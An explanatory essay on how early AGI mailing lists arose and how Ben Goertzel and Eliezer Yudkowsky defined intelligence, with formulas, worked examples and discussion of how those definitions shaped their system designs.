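# How the early artificial general intelligence mailing lists defined intelligence, and how definitions shape AGI research

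## The mailing lists, the people and the term "artificial general intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle a wide range of tasks, including tasks its builders never planned for. The term caught on through a small group of researchers and entrepreneurs who, between about 2001 and 2007, argued by email over what intelligence is and how to build it in general form. They never agreed on a definition, and people who held different definitions built different things. For example, researchers who define intelligence as good prediction have reason to work on compressing text, while those who define it as coping with too little time and knowledge have reason to work on a logic that tolerates mistakes.

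### Three lists

Extropians was the oldest of the three mailing lists where most of this took place. It belonged to the circle around the Extropy Institute, an organisation of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to exceed the limits of the human body and mind. Artificial intelligence was one of many topics on the list. The list was busy by August 1997, when Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, joined a thread about whether the first country to master nanotechnology would rule the world.

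Yudkowsky, who soon became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, started SL4 for people who had tired of beginners' questions. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate calmly. SL4 was running by October 2000, when Yudkowsky mentioned on Extropians having traded comments there with the mathematician Ben Goertzel. It had moderators and a narrow range of topics, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. The list was still active in April 2004, when Goertzel (2004), in *RE: I'm making my move!*, wished luck to a newcomer who had just announced their own AGI project.

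The third list, called AGI, existed by 2 November 2002, when its founder, Goertzel, posted to it in an exchange with another member, James Rogers, about how infinite computing power relates to general intelligence. Goertzel remembers founding the list in 2004, together with a sister list on the Singularity. Perhaps the sister list began in 2004, or the AGI list changed hosts that year.

Several of the regulars already knew one another from Webmind Inc., which Goertzel had run in New York. The company spent the late 1990s trying to build a thinking machine. Pei Wang was Goertzel's first paid employee there and its director of research. Shane Legg also worked at Webmind, then took a doctorate under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind, as Goertzel recounts in the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*. Webmind had folded by the middle of 2001. Goertzel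 and Wang carried on as the Real AI Institute. They appealed for $500,000 in donations and hoped to put a "baby" digital mind on the institute's website by the end of March 2002.

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, also had little money, and he offered recruits mainly "equity and satisfaction" in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002). Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who specialised in data compression, and Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist and critic of the mathematical definitions, were prominent in the later arguments.

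### Where the name came from

Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, before anyone on the lists is known to have done so. It appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that Gubrud wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over in almost any phase of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems need not resemble a brain or be conscious. The definition's focus on replacing people fits Gubrud's fear that a weapons industry could expand without tired or reluctant workers to slow it down.

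The earliest known list post to contain the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is an advertisement, *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops* (Voss, 2001). Voss posted it to the Extropians list on 23 December 2001, inviting readers to one-day sessions in San Diego, Los Angeles and the Bay Area about "my company's AGI model (artificial general intelligence)" and the company's business plans. He spelled out the abbreviation, presumably because few readers knew it.

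Goertzel was still using the term "Real AI". In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) defined this as programs with general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy, and contrasted it with the specialised problems that occupied the rest of the field. In February 2002, in *New Novamente team members sought*, Goertzel (2002) again promised SL4 readers a "Real AI", this time from Novamente, the successor to Webmind.

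In the usual story, the term was coined as a book title. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that "in 2002 or so" he and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a collection provisionally titled "Real AI". They worried that the title would be controversial, since a chess program is real AI too. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel gave the same account in 2013, in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. On the podcast, though, he credited "either Shane Legg or Peter Voss" and guessed that both believe they invented the term. Voss, in an interview for Intel, recalled that all three of them settled on the title together.

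The dated posts do not fit the story very well. Voss had used the phrase publicly before 2002. Yudkowsky (2002), in *PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gave the forthcoming book's title as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence" on 21 April 2002. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The nature of academia*, gave the same title on 7 November. The phrase therefore entered the book's title as part of the subtitle and appeared alongside "Real AI" for at least six months, whereas Goertzel remembers it simply replacing "Real AI".

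None of this rules Legg out. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online overview of the field, dates the start of work on the book to 2001, so Legg could have suggested the term earlier than Goertzel thinks, or Legg and Voss could have chosen the same three ordinary words independently. The discussion was private, so we can't tell from the public posts what happened. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, and nothing in Voss's post suggests that he knew of it.

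Wang wanted "general artificial intelligence", because Chinese puts the words in that order. Goertzel says on the podcast that the others rejected this because of how Americans would pronounce "GAI". They also passed over "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a rude name for IBM's chess machine Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "General intelligence" had a respectable meaning in psychology, where it names the g factor, the common element that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

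Goertzel had adopted the new name by 20 May 2002. *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel, 2002) sets out a questionnaire for comparing rival approaches to "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". The book took much longer to appear. Goertzel dates its publication to 2005 and Wang to 2006, and the copyright page gives 2007. In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that they were naming a body of work that had no name, though the name had by then been in use on the lists for at least five years. *agi (disambiguation)* (jasmi) notes that in 2011 Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were calling AGI the emerging term of art for "real" AI, so the book's discarded title was still being used to explain the term that replaced it.

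### Narrow and general

A task-specific definition of intelligence measures how well a machine does one job, while a general definition measures how well it does across many. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, is excellent by the task-specific standard. Suppose a general test averaged a machine's scores on a hundred tasks, including chess, booking a journey and learning a card game from its printed rules. Deep Blue would score one out of a hundred because it can only play chess, and a ten-year-old who plays chess badly would score well above it by doing better on the other tasks.

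Someone could cheat on such a test by bolting a hundred narrow programs together. That is why Goertzel and Pennachin did not stop at variety. Their loose definition asks for systems that solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and that also learn to solve problems unknown to them when their makers built them. The bolted-together machine fails on task 101. (They asked for "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" as well, which has no obvious connection with generality and which others in the group did not always require.)

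No physical machine can be good at everything, and Goertzel lists this among the weak points of the name "artificial general intelligence". Wang's overview, which he was still updating in 2026, gives several meanings of "general". Many people mean the ability to solve any problem that humans can solve, and Wang sees this meaning behind much of the current argument about large language models. Hutter's mathematical agent, AIXI, is general over all computable problems, a precise standard that no real computer can meet. Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, is general in a weaker sense, because it can attempt any problem it can represent but may not succeed. Wang acknowledges that critics call this sense vague.

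### The complaint against mainstream AI

Wang (2007) gave the group's standard history in a talk in Shanghai that June. AI began with the goal of building a thinking machine. A few ambitious projects tried to build one and failed, and in the 1970s and 1980s the mainstream turned to solutions for particular domains.

Goertzel and Pennachin described the failures in more detail. The General Problem Solver broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could solve them. It could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it learned nothing. Cyc, which began in the mid-1980s, was an attempt to write all of common sense in formal logic by hand, and that labour drew the project away from its original aim. SOAR, once a candidate for human-level intelligence, became a tool for modelling human thought in limited domains. Japan's Fifth Generation project was an attempt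 to integrate all the pieces, and it collapsed. Goertzel and Pennachin blamed its lack of any theory of mind, and thought their colleagues had wrongly concluded that integrated projects are a bad idea. They wrote that work on general intelligence had come to look like work on a perpetual motion machine.

Mainstream researchers argued, reasonably, that solutions to small problems would eventually add up. Goertzel and Pennachin partly agreed, but objected that the best way to build one faculty alone is often quite different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind, so separately perfected parts may not fit together. A related complaint concerns the mainstream method, which *AGI CogSci* describes as first specifying the function that should turn each input into the desired output, and then looking for an algorithm. This works for chess, but nobody can write the specification for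 a task that neither the machine nor its designer has met yet.

"Given up" was too strong. The preface to the same book reports growing academic interest over the three years of its making, including small workshops on "Human-Level Intelligence". Goertzel told MIRI that the first AGI workshop, held in Bethesda in 2006, had revealed many researchers who privately had such ambitions but kept quiet to protect their reputations. Goertzel had a stake in this account, and said that a main purpose of building a community was to attract money and collaborators for Goertzel's own projects. The group had not yet done better either, since the editors acknowledged that none of the approaches in the book had been "terribly successful" as AGI, although several had proved useful in specialised domains.

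### Saying what intelligence is

A dictionary definition is correct if it matches how people use the word. A researcher chooses a working definition to set a goal, and others can judge it by whether that goal is clear and worth reaching. Wang later proposed formal criteria for this judgment.

In January 2002, Colin Hales discussed definitions of intelligence with Goertzel on the Extropians list. Hales had found nothing useful in dictionaries and had been putting together definitions as personal observations. Goertzel suggested one that referred to achieving complex goals. Hales (2002), in *RE: intelligence*, replied that he had not really considered measurability until then, asked to borrow Goertzel's wording, and noted the problem of finding a standard against which to "calibrate" an AI. Common usage is little help in finding one. In 2007 Legg and Hutter published a collection of about 70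 informal definitions, which Goertzel describes as coming from various branches of science and engineering. A list that long is good evidence that the word has no single agreed meaning, but it doesn't help a programmer choose which definition to implement.

Researchers could adopt a working definition without thinking it final. Adams, Arel, Bach and several co-authors (2011) later settled on "a pragmatic goal" for measuring progress towards AGI and treated it as a provisional starting point.

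Most attempts to make a definition exact use the same picture. There is an agent, the system that acts, and an environment, the world it acts in, and they take turns. At step *t* the agent produces an action *a*ₜ. The environment returns an observation *o*ₜ and a reward *r*ₜ, which is just a number. The agent picks its next action in the light of everything that has happened so far. If the interaction lasts *m* steps, the agent's value in that environment is its expected total reward:

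V = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ]

In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the board after the opponent's reply, and the reward is zero until the end of the game, when a win brings 1. If an experimenter swaps the chessboard for a maze, the agent still takes actions and receives observations and rewards, so the same agent can earn a score in both. Unlike a narrow definition of intelligence, which fixes one environment, a general definition combines the scores from many, so people have to argue about which environments to include and how much each should count.

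On the AI Podcast, Goertzel called definitions of intelligence in terms of expected reward "pathological in various ways". He preferred the approach of David Weinbaum, who describes an intelligent system as one that keeps revising and improving itself along with its surroundings, without maximising a single fixed quantity.

One way to decide how much each environment should count is to favour the simple ones, and that calls for a measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity is such a measure. It comes from algorithmic information theory, which Goertzel and Pennachin trace to the work of Ray Solomonoff, Gregory Chaitin and Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1960s. The complexity of an object *x* is the length of the shortest program *p* that makes a chosen reference computer *U* print *x* and stop:

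K(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

The Python instruction `print("01"*500)` prints 1,000 alternating bits, 010101 and so on. It has 15 characters, or 120 bits at eight bits each, and three more characters are enough to print a million bits of the same pattern. For a record of 1,000 coin flips, the shortest program almost certainly quotes the whole sequence, so it is about 1,000 bits long. This is because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits. Each program prints at most one sequence, so programs that short can produce fewer than one sequence in a thousand.

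Something can look random without being complex in this sense. For example, a short program can compute the first million binary digits of pi, even though they seem as patternless as coin flips.

The measure depends on the reference computer. Switching computers changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long strings but can matter a great deal for short ones. The measure is also impossible to compute in general. Finding K(*x*) by search would require running every shorter program to see whether it prints *x*, but some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Anyone can still establish an upper limit by producing a program that prints *x*. A compressed file gives such a limit, because the file and the software that unpacks it together form a program that prints the original.

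## Ben Goertzel: achieving complex goals in complex environments

For years, Goertzel defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", the definition he offered Hales in January 2002. In *intelligence*, posted to the Extropians list on 20 January, Goertzel (2002) gave two versions, "the ability to achieve a variety of complex goals" and the same phrase with "in complex environments" added. He thought that a suitable mathematical account of complexity would make the definition rigorous, but conceded that the result would be hard to attach to an IQ test, since such accounts rely on "slippery things like Universal Turing Machines".

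J. R. Molloy (2002), in *Re: intelligence*, objected that afternoon that the definition sounded like "a good definition of competence". Molloy wrote that a competent fungus would also meet it, "with or without the help of an intelligent mycologist", and preferred to define intelligence as the ability to solve problems and answer questions correctly.

The fungus is a fair example, because it finds food, fights off bacteria and spreads through soil full of competitors. Goertzel had used a similar example himself in his *Structure of Intelligence* (1993). The psychologist Robert Sternberg held that intelligent thought aims at adapting to an environment, shaping it or choosing it, and Goertzel objected that the cockroach is very well adapted, probably better than we are. Goertzel's own definition escapes this objection only if the fungus's goals turn out to be much less complex than the mycologist's.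 In that case the fungus has a little intelligence instead of none, which seems tolerable. Molloy's alternative doesn't really avoid the difficulty, because finding food in soil is a problem too.

### From patterns to intelligence

Goertzel traced the definition to the 1993 book, but he worded it differently there. He began with a line from *Robots on Your Doorstep*, a 1975 book by Winkless and Browning, that defines intelligence as the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions. He turned this into "the ability to maximize A under unpredictable conditions", where A is a number measuring how well the system's state suits its situation. In *Chaotic Logic* (1994), he wrote of optimising "complex functions of complex environments", and his examples included finding a mate and building a transistor; by 2002 he had replaced functions with goals.

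The formal version starts with patterns. A pattern in an object is a simpler way of producing that object. Suppose a program *y*, given some data *z*, produces the object *x*. Then the pair (*y*, *z*) is a pattern in *x* if

|*y*| + |*z*| + C(*y*, *z*) < |*x*|

The bars stand for complexity, which for strings and programs is simply length, and C is the number of steps the program takes. Goertzel lets the user put a weight on each term, and the weight on C is often zero. *Structure of Intelligence* has an example with 25 digits:

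1000110001100011000110001

Someone could produce this string by taking 11111 and replacing every 1 with 10001. In the book's notation, the instruction takes 11 symbols and the data takes 5. The total of 16 is less than the string's 25, so the pair is a pattern. If each of the five replacements counts as a step, the total rises to 21, still below 25. The "intensity" of the pattern is the proportion saved, (25 − 16)/25 = 0.36, or 0.16 with the steps included. A record of 25 coin flips will usually contain no pattern.

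Goertzel then defined an object's complexity as the total amount of pattern in it. This differs from Kolmogorov complexity, which is highest for random strings and which he thought would be better described as "lack of structure". On his measure, "structural complexity", a random string scores lowest and a row of zeros scores very little. He suggested that a person would score higher than a tree, and a tree higher than a bacterium, because there is more to say about a person.

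Patterns overlap, so adding up their sizes can count the same bits twice. Suppose a picture shows a circle next to a square. A 40-bit program draws the circle and a 30-bit program draws the square, but 10 of those 30 bits repeat line-drawing instructions from the first program. The procedure in *Chaotic Logic* counts only what is new at each stage, which gives 40 + 20 = 60 bits. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the full total cannot be computed in general, so in practice researchers have to use a limited class of patterns, such as repeated sequences.

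A complex environment is one that nobody can predict in detail but that has a roughly predictable structure. No forecaster can give the temperature in London at noon on a date ten years away, for example, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. If past patterns gave no clue to future ones, no mind could cope, and if everything were predictable, coping would take little intelligence. Goertzel placed chess near the predictable end. In 1993, chess programs could play at championship level, but no machine could walk through the streets of New York as rats do.

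In 1993 Goertzel combined these ideas by scoring a system on one goal at a time. He multiplied the accuracy with which the system achieves the goal, the proportion of environments in which it does so, and the unpredictability of those environments. He then multiplied the result by the difficulty of the goal, because some goals are so easy that any action will do. A system's intelligence is its best score:

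intelligence = max over goals of (accuracy × proportion of environments × unpredictability × difficulty)

Suppose a set of environments has an unpredictability of 4, in a made-up unit. A thermostat that achieves a goal of difficulty 1 with accuracy 1 in all of them scores 1 × 1 × 4 × 1 = 4. A delivery robot that achieves a goal of difficulty 10 with accuracy 0.9 in half of them scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 × 10 = 18.

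Taking the maximum is an odd choice for a theory of general intelligence, because a system with one superb skill can outscore a system with a hundred good ones. Goertzel had dropped it by March 2002. Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, graded a system by the total complexity of all the goals it can achieve and the environments in which it can achieve them. He did not insist on a formula, because any formula would involve arbitrary decisions, and he noted that nobody had yet used the formal definitions in a calculation or proof. In 1993 he had already admitted to having "no apparent means" of estimating any particular entity's intelligence. Others on the lists also disputed the foundations. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Patterns and intelligence*, traced a disagreement with Goertzel about brains and evolution to their different definitions of intelligence and pattern.

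### Can a finite system be general?

In November 2002, on the AGI list, Goertzel told James Rogers that the general problem of intelligence can't be solved without infinite computing resources. Rogers replied that a properly designed system could tune itself to whatever problems it regularly met, as people do. Goertzel agreed, but pointed out that this only enlarges the class of problems the system can solve. Adapting a line from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, he wrote, "You can't solve a twenty-pound problem with a ten-pound AGI program." For any finite system, the class of solvable problems is still zero per cent of all the problems that mathematics can express.

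Kolmogorov complexity gives a simple case. Suppose the task is to recite a particular string from memory, and the system's program and memory together take up a million bits. The system cannot recite a string whose complexity is well above a million bits, because then the system itself would be a shorter program for the string. Only finitely many strings fall below this limit, so there are infinitely many the system cannot recite. Since no system can do everything, different systems will be good at different things. In 2007 Goertzel added that people might not be able to understand the goals and environments most relevant to an AGI sufficiently unlike us.

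This is a problem for the word "general". If generality is the percentage of all possible problems that a system can solve, a human being and a thermostat both score zero. Restricting the test to a finite number of environments doesn't help if they all count equally. Suppose a system sees one binary digit and has to predict the next. There are four possible environments: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A system that always predicts a repeat is right in 00 and 11 and wrong in the other two. Every other rule also gets two out of four. Theorems of this kind are called "No Free Lunch" results. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proved one for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, and took it as a reason to propose a less abstract measure.

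So anyone who calls a system general has to give some environments more weight than others. If one machine can do everything another can and more, no choice of weights will put it behind. But most comparisons people care about depend on the weights. A ten-year-old beats Deep Blue on almost anyone's list of tasks, but not on a list that consists mostly of chess.

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, built the weights into the definition. What he called "pragmatic general intelligence" is an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, with each goal and environment counting according to its assumed probability. In simplified form:

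intelligence = sum over environments *E* and goals *G* of P(*E*) × P(*G* in *E*) × success at *G* in *E*

Suppose 90% of the tasks are housework and 10% are chess. A household robot that succeeds at 80% of the housework and wins 10% of its chess games scores 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73. A perfect chess machine that can do nothing else scores 0.10. If 10% of the tasks are housework and 90% are chess, the robot scores 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 and the chess machine scores 0.90.

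The chess machine is now the more intelligent of the two, but it still has only one skill. Goertzel therefore proposed a separate "degree of generality" to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. He also defined an "efficient" version of the measure, which adjusts the score for the computing resources the agent uses.

This gives "general" a usable meaning, though whoever sets the weights strongly influences the ranking. If a machine has to work among people, the weights can be based roughly on the tasks people face, and reasonable judges would probably not differ too much. The measure is much less helpful for comparing people with a very alien intelligence, because each side could choose weights that give it the higher score.

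### Good grades and coffee

Goertzel had already suggested a less formal way to make the definition practical. In April 2007, on the Singularity list, Joshua Fox asked AGI builders what evidence they had that their designs would work, and Mike Tintner complained that Goertzel's site and papers lacked a good definition of AGI. Goertzel restated his definition and said the general theory was "just not very useful". To make it useful, he wrote, one has to name particular goals and environments, such as getting good grades at online universities. Connecting this example to the mathematics would require proving how complex the grades and the universities are, which he thought would be "very tedious and boring work".

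A degree is a useful test because it covers many topics, and because the university sets the work and awards the grades, so the machine's builders cannot tailor the tasks to suit it. Goertzel's "University of Phoenix test", named after an American university with many online students, required essays and live discussion with other people as well as exams.

James Ratcliff replied that "this really gets back to the Turing test", in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. He had no objection to that, provided the judges did not type in junk to trip the machine up. The two tests overlap, since a machine that can take part in a seminar can hold a conversation. But a judge in a Turing test tries to expose the machine, so it has to hide any superhuman ability, such as very fast arithmetic. A lecturer only marks the work, so the machine is not penalised for doing better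 than the other students.

Ratcliff also suggested drawing up 1,000 tasks of varying complexity and testing an AGI on 100 of them. This test is closer to Goertzel's definition than Goertzel's own example, because it keeps the variety of tasks and the grading by complexity. Neither proposal would have satisfied Richard Loosemore, who argued in the same thread that only another intelligence can decide what counts as a "goal".

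Goertzel later proposed a similar test for robots. In the "coffee test", which MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) credits to Goertzel and colleagues in 2012, a robot has to enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee. It must find the machine and the coffee and discover what the buttons do. The idea came from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who had predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build such a robot. The task is harder than it sounds because the house is unfamiliar. Still, the university test is the better test of generality, because coffee is one goal in one kind of environment, and a company could build a robot that passes and can do little else.

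### From Novamente to OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel was building software while these arguments went on. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) lists four systems: Webmind (1997–2001), the Novamente Cognition Engine (2001–2008), OpenCog (2008–2021) and its new version, OpenCog Hyperon.

Novamente had separate modules for specialised tasks such as language and reasoning, and Goertzel expected them to make one another more intelligent by interacting. Another mechanism was meant to learn and revise the system's procedures, and Goertzel hoped that the system would eventually rewrite its own source code. The questionnaire he wrote for AGI designers in May 2002 gives an idea of how much he thought a design had to cover. It has 27 headings, from memory and causality to personality and belief systems, with 28 questions on knowledge representation alone. It has four questions about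 the system's goals and one about the kind of environment it will operate in, but no question anywhere about how the designer defines intelligence.

OpenCog also combined several methods, including probabilistic logic, program learning, clustering and a mechanism for allocating attention. In Goertzel's theory, these methods work on a shared network of knowledge, so that one can help when another gets stuck. He calls this "cognitive synergy". For instance, if a logical reasoner has a million possible deductions to choose from, a pattern-finding program might identify which kinds have been useful before.

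The practical results were modest. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), Goertzel reported that a partial version of the OpenCog design was controlling virtual pets and drawing new conclusions from relationships extracted from text. In 2021 he wrote that each of his systems had supported some narrow applications, and that the AGI experiments had aimed more at understanding the problem than at impressive results. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) is more optimistic, presenting Hyperon as broad and complex enough to reach and surpass human-level AGI through both autonomous learning and human teaching.

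### How much of the design follows from the definition?

Some of it does. *Chaotic Logic* argues that if the environment is unpredictable in detail but has a roughly predictable structure, an intelligent system needs to recognise patterns, remember them and assume that some will continue. This is a good argument, but it supports almost any system that learns from experience and gives no reason to prefer Novamente's collection of modules to a single large neural network.

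Goertzel based his case for the modules on the limits of computing power. In the introduction to *Structure of Intelligence*, he observed that a large enough network could be intelligent with almost none of the structure he was proposing. But signals take time to travel and stored information takes up space, so he argued that a huge, simple network would be too slow to survive in reality. He hypothesized, but did not prove, that no physically possible intelligent machine can lack any of the main components of his design.

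In 2002 Goertzel made the same point with an imaginary AI. At every moment it searches all programs up to some enormous length for a simple one that would probably have achieved its goals in the past, and then it runs that program. Writing this AI would take only "a few hundred lines of code", but running it would take an absurd amount of memory and processing power. That November he drew a similar lesson from Hutter's AIXI, that the definition sets the goal but the design has to come from ideas about efficiency.

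Goertzel later tried to connect the two more tightly. The 2009 papers start from a definition of intelligence that depends on the simplicity of goals and environments, and they measure simplicity by how easily agents with bodies can communicate something to one another. Goertzel combined this definition with assumptions about the statistics of what such agents communicate to argue for separate kinds of memory for facts, procedures, sensory episodes, attention and intentions. Each kind of memory needs its own way of creating knowledge, which the OpenCog design supplies. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe argue more broadly that any general intelligence with limited resources will have specific structures that reflect the tasks and environments it came from.

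This is the best argument for a link between the definition and the design, but it relies on assumptions that the definition doesn't include. It also appeared about eight years after work on Novamente began, so it looks more like a justification for a many-part design than its source.

Goertzel said in 2007 that he had spent some time on definitions and then "moved on to more interesting things", such as how to build an intelligent system with feasible resources. He thought that defining intelligence might help people avoid some conceptual pitfalls but would not bring AGI much closer. By 2021 he held that the old definition captures intelligence only partially, and that growth, joy and choice are worth measuring alongside skill at achieving goals.

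*OpenCog Hyperon* predicts that human-level AGI will "defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures", including any centred on language models. This is a claim about engineering, and Goertzel's definition of intelligence does not support it. A language model that achieved enough complex goals in enough complex environments would be intelligent by that definition, however simple its architecture.

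## Eliezer Yudkowsky: making a wide range of problems cheaper to solve

Yudkowsky defined general intelligence as whatever reduces the computation needed to solve a wide range of problems. He developed this definition on SL4 in April 2002 while arguing with Goertzel, who was commenting on a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter for the AGI book.

Goertzel held that any "black-box global optimization algorithm" has a kind of general intelligence. Such an algorithm improves its answers by trial and error, using no information about the problem except how good each answer is. His examples included evolution, some neural networks and some programs that search through trees of possibilities. He thought these methods use too many resources, whereas a human brain gets far more general intelligence out of the same space and time.

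In *Patterns and intelligence*, posted on 14 April, Yudkowsky called these methods "generic" rather than "general". For example, a program that makes random changes to a school timetable and keeps the ones that reduce clashes could also design a bridge if given a different scoring rule. It applies to both problems but makes neither much easier, and on a hard problem it may run for centuries. Yudkowsky complained that AI projects usually solve a tiny fraction of the cases this way, and that their developers think they have solved the whole problem.

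Goertzel and Yudkowsky largely agreed on the facts: evolution can be tried on any problem, and it wastes enormous amounts of computation. They disagreed about whether evolution should be called general, because Goertzel considered it a general intelligence with a defect, while Yudkowsky thought the waste was a reason not to use the word.

### A pattern has to save work

Goertzel defined a pattern in something as a simpler way of producing it. Yudkowsky proposed that Y is a pattern in X when Y approximates X well enough to be useful and takes less computation than X.

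Simple things are often easy to compute, but not always. A printed table of sines for every sixtieth of a degree up to 90 degrees has 5,400 entries, while the rule for calculating a sine fits on a few lines. The table is a poor way of producing sines if judged by length. But a navigator with a pencil can look up a sine in seconds and might need several minutes to calculate it, so the table is a pattern in the calculations by Yudkowsky's definition.

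The word "useful" matters too. Yudkowsky compared two programs that compute the Fibonacci sequence in different ways with two that are identical except that one has an instruction blanked out. The second pair look much more alike, but the damaged program can't replace the working one. Yudkowsky knew no good way to define similarity in the abstract, so he assumed a surrounding AI that had a problem to solve and would discard approximations that didn't help.

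Goertzel replied that his own framework already allowed "simplicity" to mean a short running time, which made Yudkowsky's definition a special case. His 1993 formula supports this, since it includes the number of steps a program takes, though often with a weight of zero. The next day Yudkowsky argued that simplicity was the special case. He added that, whatever the mathematical relationship, people who look for simple representations will pursue AI differently from people who look for complexity that makes a problem tractable. His second point seems right, and it matters more than which definition is more general.

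In the same post he defined the distance from one point to another, such as from a problem to its solution, as the computing power a particular system needs to get there. For example, a thief opening a safe with two 100-position dials may need 100 × 100 = 10,000 attempts if nothing happens until both dials are right. If the first dial clicks when it reaches the correct position, 100 + 100 = 200 attempts are enough. Yudkowsky called a problem "manageable" when a system can reach the answer through intermediate steps that it recognises as progress.

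General intelligence is then whatever shortens these distances across a wide variety of problems. If K stands for everything a system already has, including its knowledge and its built-in machinery, K contributes to general intelligence when

cost(X given K) is far below cost(X), for a wide range of problems X

Arithmetic helps with cooking, navigation and accounts, so it applies to a wider range of problems than a memorised chess opening, which helps only with chess. Yudkowsky did not say how wide the range must be or how to count the problems in it. Anyone ranking two systems with different strengths therefore has to choose how much weight to give each kind of problem, as with Goertzel's definition.

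### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Yudkowsky used the example of Kasparov's match against Deep Blue. He argued that Deep Blue has the stronger chess pattern by the simplicity definition, because its procedure is vastly simpler than Kasparov's, but that Kasparov's patterns are enormously stronger by the cost definition. According to the post, Kasparov examined 1.8 moves per second and Deep Blue 2 billion, with roughly equal results.

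The figure for Deep Blue is too high. Partisan Review (2000) printed an estimate of 300 million positions per second, and IBM's usual figure was 200 million. The figure for Kasparov is a reasonable guess. The same article gave an estimate of a few dozen to a few hundred positions per move for him, and 1.8 per second over a three-minute move comes to 324, near the top of that range. At either lower speed, Deep Blue still examined more than 100 million positions for each one that Kasparov did.

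A more serious problem is that counting positions doesn't measure computation. Yudkowsky writes in his chapter that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each carried one signal per second, Kasparov's brain would perform 100 trillion operations per second. If Deep Blue spent 10,000 operations on each of its 300 million positions, it would perform 3 trillion. Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with chess, and nobody knows how to isolate the part that does, so it isn't clear which player used less computation. Yudkowsky himself doubted whether a count of positions applies to Kasparov at all. The example does show that Kasparov needed far less search.

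### The project came before the definition

Yudkowsky had held this opinion of Deep Blue since at least September 1999, when he attributed its victory to "simply brute force" and said it could not be compared to cognition. The cost-based definition came later and gave him a reason for this opinion.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had arrived at definitions broadly like Goertzel's, with some key differences "because I was thinking about seed AI". A seed AI is a program that can understand and improve its own code, so that each improvement helps it to make the next. Yudkowsky had decided to build such a machine before he defined intelligence, and his definition followed from the problems the machine would face.

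One of these problems is deciding which new code is worth keeping. Suppose the AI writes a small piece of code that checks for conditions in which a certain concept would be relevant. Each check takes 1 unit of computation, and finding the concept by other means takes 500. If the conditions hold once in 100 checks, the AI uses 100 units to save 500. If they hold once in 1,000 checks, it uses 1,000 units to save 500, and it would do better to delete the code. The AI therefore needs to measure the computation the code uses, since the code's length wouldn't determine whether it is worth keeping.

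Yudkowsky explained the failures of earlier AI in similar terms. He described a ladder with solving the immediate problem at the bottom, acquiring expertise higher up, and building an AI that improves itself at the top. He thought programmers who wrote code only for the bottom rung were bound to "bounce off" the real problem.

### Five levels

Yudkowsky (2002) described what he thought such an AI would need in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which came out five years later as a chapter in Goertzel and Pennachin's book (Yudkowsky, 2007). It treats the mind as a "supersystem" of interdependent parts, many of them specialised for jobs inside the mind. Yudkowsky compares them to the heart, which supplies the rest of the body with oxygen. Without a heart, the whole system stops rather than becoming slower or less versatile.

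The design has five levels:

- **Code** is the bottom level, and does the work that neurons do in a brain.
- **Sensory modalities**, such as vision, turn raw input into structured images, which the mind can also call up for itself.
- **Concepts** are generalisations from those images, such as "cat" and "stove".
- **Thoughts** combine concepts, as in "the cat is near the stove".
- **Deliberation** is a train of thoughts, such as working out how to move the cat without being scratched.

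Yudkowsky took much of this from brain science. In May 2002 he pointed out that a person who imagines a cat has a roughly cat-shaped pattern of activity in the visual cortex, whereas in Novamente a thought about a cat was a proposition containing a cat symbol. He told Goertzel that "you're doing everything wrong". Goertzel had already said that the layered design alone was "fine for dogs and bunnies" but that human thought also needs a way to open concepts up and recombine their contents.

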